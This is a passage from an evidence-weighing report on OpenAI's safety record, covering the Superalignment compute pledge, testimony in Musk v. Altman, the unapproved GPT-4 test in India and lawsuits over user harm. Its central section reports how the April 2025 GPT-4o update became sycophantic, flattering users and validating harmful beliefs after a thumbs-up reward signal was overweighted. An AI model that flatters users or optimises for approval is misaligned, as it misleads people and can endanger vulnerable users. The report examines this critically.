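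Unnamed sources also cannot face questions about their motives. Most of these people probably sympathized with Leike, and some may have had other grievances against Altman. The reporters could partly make up for this by checking the claims with people on the other side. Kahn named the executives who had allegedly refused the requests and gave them a chance to answer. They did not, but their silence does not confirm the allegation. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said that they had interviewed more than 100 people and had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times. They had also spent months investigating lurid allegations about Altman's private life, which rivals were promoting, and found no evidence. They were evidently willing to drop a damaging story they could not support, which is some reason to trust the claims they kept.

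The estimate has since spread without gaining any new support. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, states without qualification that OpenAI dedicated only one to two percent of its computing power to the problem. Its only source is the article in *The New Yorker*, and it omits OpenAI's denial about the hardware and misdates the pledge to 2022. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* then reported the figure as one of the state's claims. The magazine, the court filing and the news story therefore all depend on the same four people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October 2026 and also alleged an unfulfilled pledge. Its summary of the complaints mentions no new measurement.

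### The records that would settle it

OpenAI could probably resolve most of this from its own files. The quarterly budgets from July 2023 to May 2024 would show what the team was due to receive, and the computing clusters' usage logs would show what it used and on which chips. The company's contracts for computing capacity as of July 5, 2023, would supply the missing total. Drafts of the announcement, or messages about it, might show which reading of the 20 percent the executives intended, and whether Murati or anyone else already thought it unrealistic.

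Interpreting the flex requests would require knowing how often OpenAI refused other teams, as well as how often it refused Leike's. AI chips were scarce throughout the industry in 2023, and OpenAI may have refused its other research teams just as often. If so, Leike's team still struggled for compute, but the refusals would be little evidence of whether OpenAI put products before safety. If product teams usually got what they asked for while the Superalignment team did not, the refusals would be strong evidence for his broader charge.

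Testing the company-wide version of the promise would require an account of all the compute OpenAI has used for safety since July 2023, with a definition of what it counts as safety. OpenAI could include this in the annual public report on progress toward its mission that it agreed to publish when it restructured in October 2025. In its *Update* (2026), Not For Private Gain, a group that monitors the restructuring, listed eight topics that the first report should cover, but did not include the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

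## Testimony under oath: skipped safety reviews and complaints about candor

In the spring of 2026, several former OpenAI insiders testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a federal trial in Oakland, California. Unlike the anonymous sources who told reporters about the Superalignment team's computing power, they gave their names. They described launches without safety reviews and a chief executive whose close colleagues had trouble believing him. One witness also addressed Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft's use of an early GPT-4.

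### The lawsuit and the oath

Elon Musk founded OpenAI with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever and donated $38 million to it. He sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business worth about $800 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He claimed unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which here meant using charitable donations for other purposes. He also accused Microsoft of helping. Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

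Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. A skipped safety review mattered only if it helped show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission or that its directors could not rely on Altman, so neither side had much reason to investigate one beyond that.

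Sworn testimony is still stronger evidence than a farewell post. A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits a crime. The other side's lawyer can also ask questions the witness would rather avoid, so the public hears concessions as well as accusations. But an oath adds little when a witness repeats what colleagues said, because an honest person can pass on a mistake. Each side also picks witnesses who help its case. Murati and two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, appeared only in recorded testimony, and the jury saw only segments of McCauley's.

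### The India release

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process for reviewing powerful models before release. The Deployment Safety Board ran the process and was separate from the board of directors that could hire and fire Altman. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product.

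The public first heard about the testing in India in February 2023. Microsoft had just released a new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users, and it had told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models." The statement did not indicate that the testing had involved GPT-4 or that a review had been missed.

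Kokotajlo gave a different account in June 2024, in a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing in India a version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. People had told him that Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval. The board then learned from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and according to Kokotajlo it did nothing to stop a wider release. Platformer summarized this as a release "without proper testing," though he had alleged a lack of approval, not of testing. He offered the story as an example of his broader complaint that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

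Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied the claim. He said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The evidence available that week was a secondhand story from a man who had quit in protest and a flat denial from a named spokesman, which was consistent with what Microsoft had said in 2023. Oddly, Microsoft dated the safety board's processes to 2021, but Shaw said a predecessor did the review two years later. That may only reflect when the board got its name.

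Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* later reported in a book on OpenAI that Altman had failed to tell the directors about an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt. In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in *The New Yorker*, in a passage thezvi quotes, that an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a directors' meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during the many hours of briefing she had just sat through. Jacob Hilton, who was a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored."

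Microsoft eventually withdrew its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, published by the regional Indian outlet Madhyamam. Madhyamam is the only source that places the confirmation after *The New Yorker*'s article, but the exact date doesn't affect the verdict, because an admission at any time after June 2024 reverses what Shaw said. Shaw may not have been lying, since Microsoft had been testing chat features in India since 2020 and someone may have briefed him about the older ones.

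Campbell, the policy researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, brought the India release into the trial in May 2026. She also told the court that the model posed little risk. That makes the lapse look smaller, and it makes her look more credible, because she was a witness for Musk's side and calling the model dangerous would have helped that side more. If she is right, the failure was procedural. The two companies had agreed on a check, Microsoft went ahead without it, and the people in charge of the check apparently let that pass. This matters because companies have to review a model to decide whether it is harmless, so Microsoft could not have known in advance that this one was.

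thezvi thinks the test did lasting damage anyway, by putting the character of Sydney into the text that later models trained on. The conversations that made Sydney famous, such as Roose's, came from the launch in 2023, so it is hard to blame much of that on the earlier test.

Microsoft's admission confirms one part of Kokotajlo's claim, that the company tested GPT-4 in India. The lack of approval is corroborated but not confirmed. McCauley is the most useful source on that point because she heard about the breach as a director, not as a member of Kokotajlo's circle. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell had worked at the same company and later signed the same court brief, so they may all be repeating one story that circulated there. McCauley's account may not be independent either, because her informant is unnamed and could have been any of the three.

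The allegation that the safety board did nothing after learning of the India test has the least support, since only Kokotajlo and Hilton back it. If Shaw was right that reviewers approved the 2023 release, somebody examined the model before most users got it. The board's minutes would show whether anyone also asked how the India test had gone ahead.

### Campbell on the shift from research to products

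Campbell testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there, Piedmont Exedra reported. After the directors' failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which worked on readiness for AGI. The company offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. She told the court that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without that kind of work.

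Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell also heard at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would be disbanded, but OpenAI had dissolved it that May. Either the reporter or Campbell conflated two events. The error is small, but it shows that testimony about events 18 months old still needs to be checked against dates.

Campbell's testimony supports part of Leike's warning that safety had taken second place to products. She worked on a different team and described what she had seen herself. But nobody at OpenAI would seriously deny that the company became more commercial after ChatGPT. Altman argued at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He and Campbell disagree about whether safety suffered as a result. Her best evidence that it did is the documented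 closing of two safety teams within a year, although OpenAI moved some of their staff elsewhere in the company.

Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI needed funding. When a lawyer asked about the vast computing power that AI development requires, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft, she said that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." That is contestable, because OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and the company has always held that it must build AGI, or at least be among those building it, to have any say in how that goes. If the mission is instead mainly research and advice, it requires far less computing power.

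She also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, which was awkward for Musk, whose lawyers had called her. The concession does not weaken her account of OpenAI, because a company can neglect its own procedures and still be more careful than a rival. Her opinion is also weak evidence about xAI, because she was judging it from outside.

### The former employees' brief

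A year earlier, Campbell and 11 other former employees had asked the same judge to consider their amicus brief of April 11, 2025. Such briefs let people who are not parties to a case offer the court their views. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. Most of the 12 had worked on safety research or policy, Goldman reported. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company.

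In his declaration, Markov accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements and also called OpenAI's charter a "smoke screen" that served to attract idealistic people but did nothing to restrain the company. The charter committed OpenAI to giving priority to safety research and avoiding a race to AGI that could lead it to cut corners. Markov reasoned, in part, that if Altman had lied about the contracts, he was probably lying about his commitment to the charter too. That doesn't follow, because an executive might well lie about contracts to avoid embarrassment and still mean what he says about the company's purpose.

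OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. It pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the signers now worked, had the same structure. The nonprofit still exists and owns about a quarter of the business, a stake that Microsoft's lawyer valued at $200 billion at the trial. But the signers' complaint was about the mission, and a nonprofit can be rich without having much control. *The New Yorker* found that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

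The brief is weaker evidence than Campbell's testimony. Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept it, so OpenAI's lawyers never had to answer it or had a chance to question the people who signed. It shows that 12 former employees were willing to put their names to the accusation in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who wanted Sam Altman removed, but not how many of them had seen anything the others had not.

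### Safety approvals and Altman's candor

The directors who fired Altman in November 2023 said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*). WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal, published no report. The people involved later testified under oath at the trial.

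Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for acting but had seen a pattern of behavior related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight," according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing about a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he wrote the directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other.

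Murati gave similar evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, that he was at times deceptive with her, and that he undermined her as technology chief. She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they fired him. The article reports no testimony from her about the computing pledge.

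Most of this concerns character, which is harder to check than whether the Deployment Safety Board approved something. According to Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Gizmodo's summary of *The New Yorker* probably describes the same episode. It says Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, but the claim proved unsupported when one of them asked for the paperwork. This version makes the charge sound broader than Hagey's, in which the false statement concerned two enhancements rather than the whole model. Hagey's version is consistent with Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 did go through a review.

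Even the smaller charge is serious, because the directors had no other routine way to know what the safety board had decided. If Toner had not checked, they would have gone on believing in two approvals that had never been given. Altman may have been careless, or may have mistaken a review in progress for a finished one. The safety board's records could at least show how far the other two reviews had got, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published them, so the public is relying on Toner's account of what she found.

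Altman also did not mention the India test to the directors, which counts against his candor only if he knew about it. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it. Both could be true if the advice came from people below Altman. *The New Yorker* wrote that he had "neglected" to mention the test, which implies but does not prove that he knew about it at the time.

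Sutskever's memo describes another alleged exchange. According to Gizmodo, Altman played down the need for safety approvals in a conversation with Murati and cited OpenAI's general counsel as his authority. Murati then asked the general counsel, who said he was "confused where sam got that impression." Sutskever presumably heard about both conversations from Murati, so the two of them count as one source on this point, and the general counsel is the independent witness.

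Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, may have been referring to the same incident when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and one of Musk's paid experts. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He knew nothing about the release itself and was answering a hypothetical, so his answer is not evidence that the events took place.

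Altman rejected these portrayals, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His answer was as general as the accusation, and Ortutay and O'Brien's account does not show him addressing the safety approvals individually. His lawyers could point out that two of his critics had wanted him back. Sutskever had signed the letter calling for his reinstatement and said he regretted his part in the firing.

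Neither of them took back the accusation. Sutskever said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati said it had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." Someone can think both that a chief executive misleads people and that firing him overnight would ruin the business. Murati's demand for a fuller justification is better evidence for Altman, because she knew him at least as well as the directors did and evidently did not think the reasons they had given her were enough.

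Some witnesses had interests of their own. Murati runs an AI startup, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication." She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs more support than the others'.

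OpenAI's witnesses had equally clear interests in the case. Brockman, a defendant, said that the mission had always been his first goal and that Musk had wanted sole control. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reports that several people disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit on the last day of testimony. One was the company's "chief futurist," who said Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety. His story may well be true, but it is about Musk's temper and does not help establish whether OpenAI skipped safety reviews.

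Kokotajlo lost trust in OpenAI's leadership without knowing what went on behind the scenes. Several people who did know have now testified under oath that they also distrusted Altman, and Sutskever had put his distrust in writing before Kokotajlo left. Their accounts corroborate Kokotajlo's distrust, but whether Altman meant to deceive anyone remains disputed. In Sutskever's memos and the notes of Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs Anthropic, *The New Yorker* found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only a long accumulation of incidents that a reader might dismiss individually.

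### The verdict

The jurors never decided which of the two men was telling the truth, although SecurityWeek had written during the trial that they would. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors answered the first question on the verdict form by finding that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claims from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong.

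Musk and OpenAI had argued over when the limitations period began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the cap on investors' profits. The judge had twice declined to settle the question because it depended on disputed facts. The jury sided with OpenAI and also found that the claim against Microsoft was filed too late.

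The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The jury decided a question about dates, and it would have had to give the same answer even if every witness against Altman had been telling the truth. The verdict therefore neither confirms nor refutes anything the departing researchers said about OpenAI. Savitt was wrong when he told reporters afterwards that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts." Molo was more accurate in saying that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust," though his belief that he would have won on that claim is only a lawyer's opinion of his own case.

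Molo said on the day of the verdict that he planned to appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn factual findings. A successful appeal would probably only lead to another trial, where the jury would still have to decide whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, not whether it reviewed its models properly.

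## Company admissions: what OpenAI said about its sycophantic model

At the Musk trial, Altman responded to accusations about his candor with a general denial, but OpenAI had been far more specific a year earlier about a faulty ChatGPT update. In late April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model for most users. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or agreeing could harm them. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and in the second it admitted releasing the update even though some of its own testers had doubts. That admission is directly relevant to Leike's warning that products were taking priority over safety.

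### How the update went wrong

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous." Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and covers both the training and the decision to release. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, found the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure.

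OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's behavior partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually marks a real mistake, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them.

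Such a signal can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one if it is given enough weight. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. The honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6, if user feedback counts for a fifth of the total, but the flattering one scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, if it counts for two fifths. OpenAI believed that something like this happened when it combined the new signal with other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

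OpenAI's pre-release checks did not catch the problem. Automated tests of skills and behavior generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small group trying the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI had discouraged it in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while."

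Experienced staff also talked with each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls vibe checks. Some reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce small updates and their known limitations. It also said it would let behavior problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

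### Leike's warning and the admission

OpenAI's account confirms that it released the model despite a warning from people whose job was to evaluate it, and that it had no release test for sycophancy, a known fault. Altman and Brockman had written in May 2024 that it was fine if OpenAI's safety bar delayed releases, but the company did not delay this one even though it had a reason to.

By OpenAI's account, the testers were worried about the model's tone and style, so the company could argue that it never overrode a safety objection. This is a reasonable defense of the people who made the decision, since an odd-sounding chatbot is usually a quality problem. It is a weaker defense of the company, which had chosen to treat the model's personality as separate from safety. After the update, OpenAI conceded that sycophancy could endanger users' mental health and that its review of general behavior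 had been less robust than its review of the risks it formally tracked.

The admission does not establish a motive. A company that cared only about growth would have released a model that users liked, but so might one that sincerely believed their approval meant the model was helping them. The April 2025 decision also cannot show what OpenAI was like when Leike resigned eleven months earlier. It suggests at most that a test missing in 2025 was also missing in May 2024, unless OpenAI had dropped it in between. Leike had also been thinking mainly of much more capable future systems and the resources for controlling them, which the two posts do not discuss.

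OpenAI's admission is strong evidence of what happened, because the company had the records and reason to play the episode down, and many employees could have contradicted a false account. It is less reliable about the causes, because a company can choose which true things to emphasize. Blaming a bad mixture of reward signals presents the problem as an error engineers can fix, while blaming pressure to increase usage would implicate management. OpenAI also hedged its explanation, calling it an early assessment and writing that the changes "may have played a part." It described no experiment that would test the explanation, such as retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal and checking whether the flattery stopped.

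### What employees told *The New York Times*

The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their accounts broadly match OpenAI's but differ on three points that matter to Leike's warning.

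OpenAI had written that trial users liked the update. Four employees told the reporters that users were also more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests track, but gives no indication that daily return had helped HH stand out.

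The employees also described a clearer warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, and the article places this before the release. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. It therefore remains disputed whether the people who approved the release knew of specific concerns about sycophancy or only of a vague unease. The Slack channel's dates and membership would do much to settle this.

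The third difference concerns the rollback, in which OpenAI told users they were getting back a version with "more balanced" behavior. That version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described in a post as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. The return to GG supports Leike's warning better than HH does, because OpenAI withdrew HH within days of seeing its fault but returned hundreds of millions of people to GG knowing it had a milder form of the same fault.

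OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return because that shows they find ChatGPT useful. But users also returned to HH, the sycophantic model, so this measure cannot distinguish a helpful chatbot from a flattering one.

Some of the investigation's findings favor OpenAI. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts who tested it agreed that it was safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, though, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The memo shows that managers were watching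 how the safer model affected the business, but it does not show that they weakened the model to meet the target.

Internal records could reveal more about motive. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about both sycophancy and user retention.

### Adler's challenge and OpenAI's figures

On October 14, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and would soon allow erotic conversations for verified adults. Fortune (2025) reported that, after criticism, he said erotic conversations were only one example of giving adults more freedom and that mental health safeguards would stay.

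Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, replied in a *New York Times* essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He had led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when it banned erotic uses of its models, partly because it lacked the tools to manage them safely. He wrote that if OpenAI now thought the danger had passed, it should prove it, and he called for regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter. He also accused the company of ignoring well-known risks and said that a test for sycophancy could cost less than $10 in computing power.

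Adler had left OpenAI before the April update, and his evidence that the company had not tested for sycophancy was its own admission. His essay therefore does not independently confirm that fact, though his estimate of the cost of testing makes the omission harder to excuse. In an earlier post, he had asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, which is a harder question.

On October 27, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It gave only percentages, which The Decoder and others multiplied by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

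| Sign detected in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the total is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million people. The lower figure is the total if the two largest groups contain the same people and include everyone in the smaller groups, and the higher figure is the total if nobody is in more than one group.

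These detection rates count users whose conversations matched OpenAI's descriptions of distress, and a match can be wrong. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and that the detection system caught 80 percent of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, it would add about 240,000 false alarms. The total would be 560,000, the same as in the table, but over 40 percent of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote but gave no error rate. The system must also miss some people, so the true numbers could be higher.

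Even a perfect count would not measure the harm ChatGPT did. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots, and any product with 800 million users will have many such people. Someone who mentions a suicide plan to ChatGPT may have had it already, and they count toward the 0.15 percent whether the reply made things worse, made no difference or persuaded them to call for help.

To estimate harm, researchers would need a comparison, such as one between similar people who do and do not use ChatGPT. OpenAI could also run the same detection system on conversations from before, during and after the sycophantic updates. The published figures do not allow that comparison over time because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they come from a sample taken after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

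Adler made a similar complaint, that OpenAI had left out the historical comparison needed to show improvement. He was right that OpenAI hadn't compared its users over time, but it had compared its models' replies. Clinicians who rated answers to difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On an automated test of hard mental-health conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI wrote those standards itself, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also picked conversations likely to cause failures, so neither set of results describes ordinary use. The results still make it likely that the replies improved, but whether users are doing better is untested.

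### Later figures and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's later posts did not supply the trend that Adler had asked for. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates of distress. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, another measure of the model's replies rather than its users. By September, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the 2025 rates, that would mean 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning, but OpenAI had warned that the rates might change materially.

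Other writers have left out such cautions. Bentley (2026) wrote in the journal *JMIR AI* that OpenAI had reported about 1.2 million weekly users indicating a suicide plan or intent. OpenAI's post referred to indicators of "potential" planning and gave no number of people.

Clinical studies start with patients, so they come closer to measuring harm. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, described a study from a large medical center in which 61 percent of the cases linked to chatbots involved people in their first episode of psychosis. That suggests who may be most vulnerable, but it cannot show how many of them would have become ill anyway.

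In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, a small step toward the regular reporting Adler wanted. OpenAI reported that teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours at a time. The same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the teenage version an unacceptable risk. Its testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts became active, which can take hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a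 timely alert.

GPT-4o outlasted the scandal by most of a year. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then restored it for paying users who missed its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered the personality its admirers wanted. The company did not mention sycophancy, so the withdrawal is not an admission that the model was unsafe. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI also said outside developers could keep using GPT-4o in their own products.

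## Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

Many of the lawsuits that ChatGPT users and their families have brought against OpenAI center on GPT-4o. The plaintiffs say the model deepened delusions or encouraged suicide. Some of their lawyers also accuse OpenAI of rushing it to market in May 2024, and quote Leike's line about shiny products in support. How much such a complaint supports his warning depends on where each allegation came from.

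### The cases

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026).

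Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

California allows one judge to handle similar suits from different counties. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 cases on February 3, including the Raines' and the seven from November, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By December 1 there were 33 suits and Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

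Other suits concern violence against third parties. In April 2026, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued in federal court, alleging that OpenAI had failed to report the shooter after her account was flagged for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. Later suits alleged that public relations officials, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this account. The allegation is much easier to check than Leike's posts because it concerns one recommendation and one decision, and OpenAI presumably has records of both.

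Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. A state suing over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Insiders' warnings matter more in such a case because they bear on what OpenAI knew when it made the claims. But Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints share long passages, so the complaints amount to a single set of allegations.

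### One complaint, sorted by origin

Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI and Altman on June 11, 2026, after her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. The allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* come from several sources, and the table shows what each adds to the warning about putting products before safety.

| Origin | What Carrier's lawyers took from it | What it adds to the warning |
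|---|---|---|
| Departing staff | Leike's line about shiny products | Nothing, because it is the warning itself |
| Press reports | One week of safety testing, and testimony from the Musk trial | Nothing beyond the original reporting and testimony |
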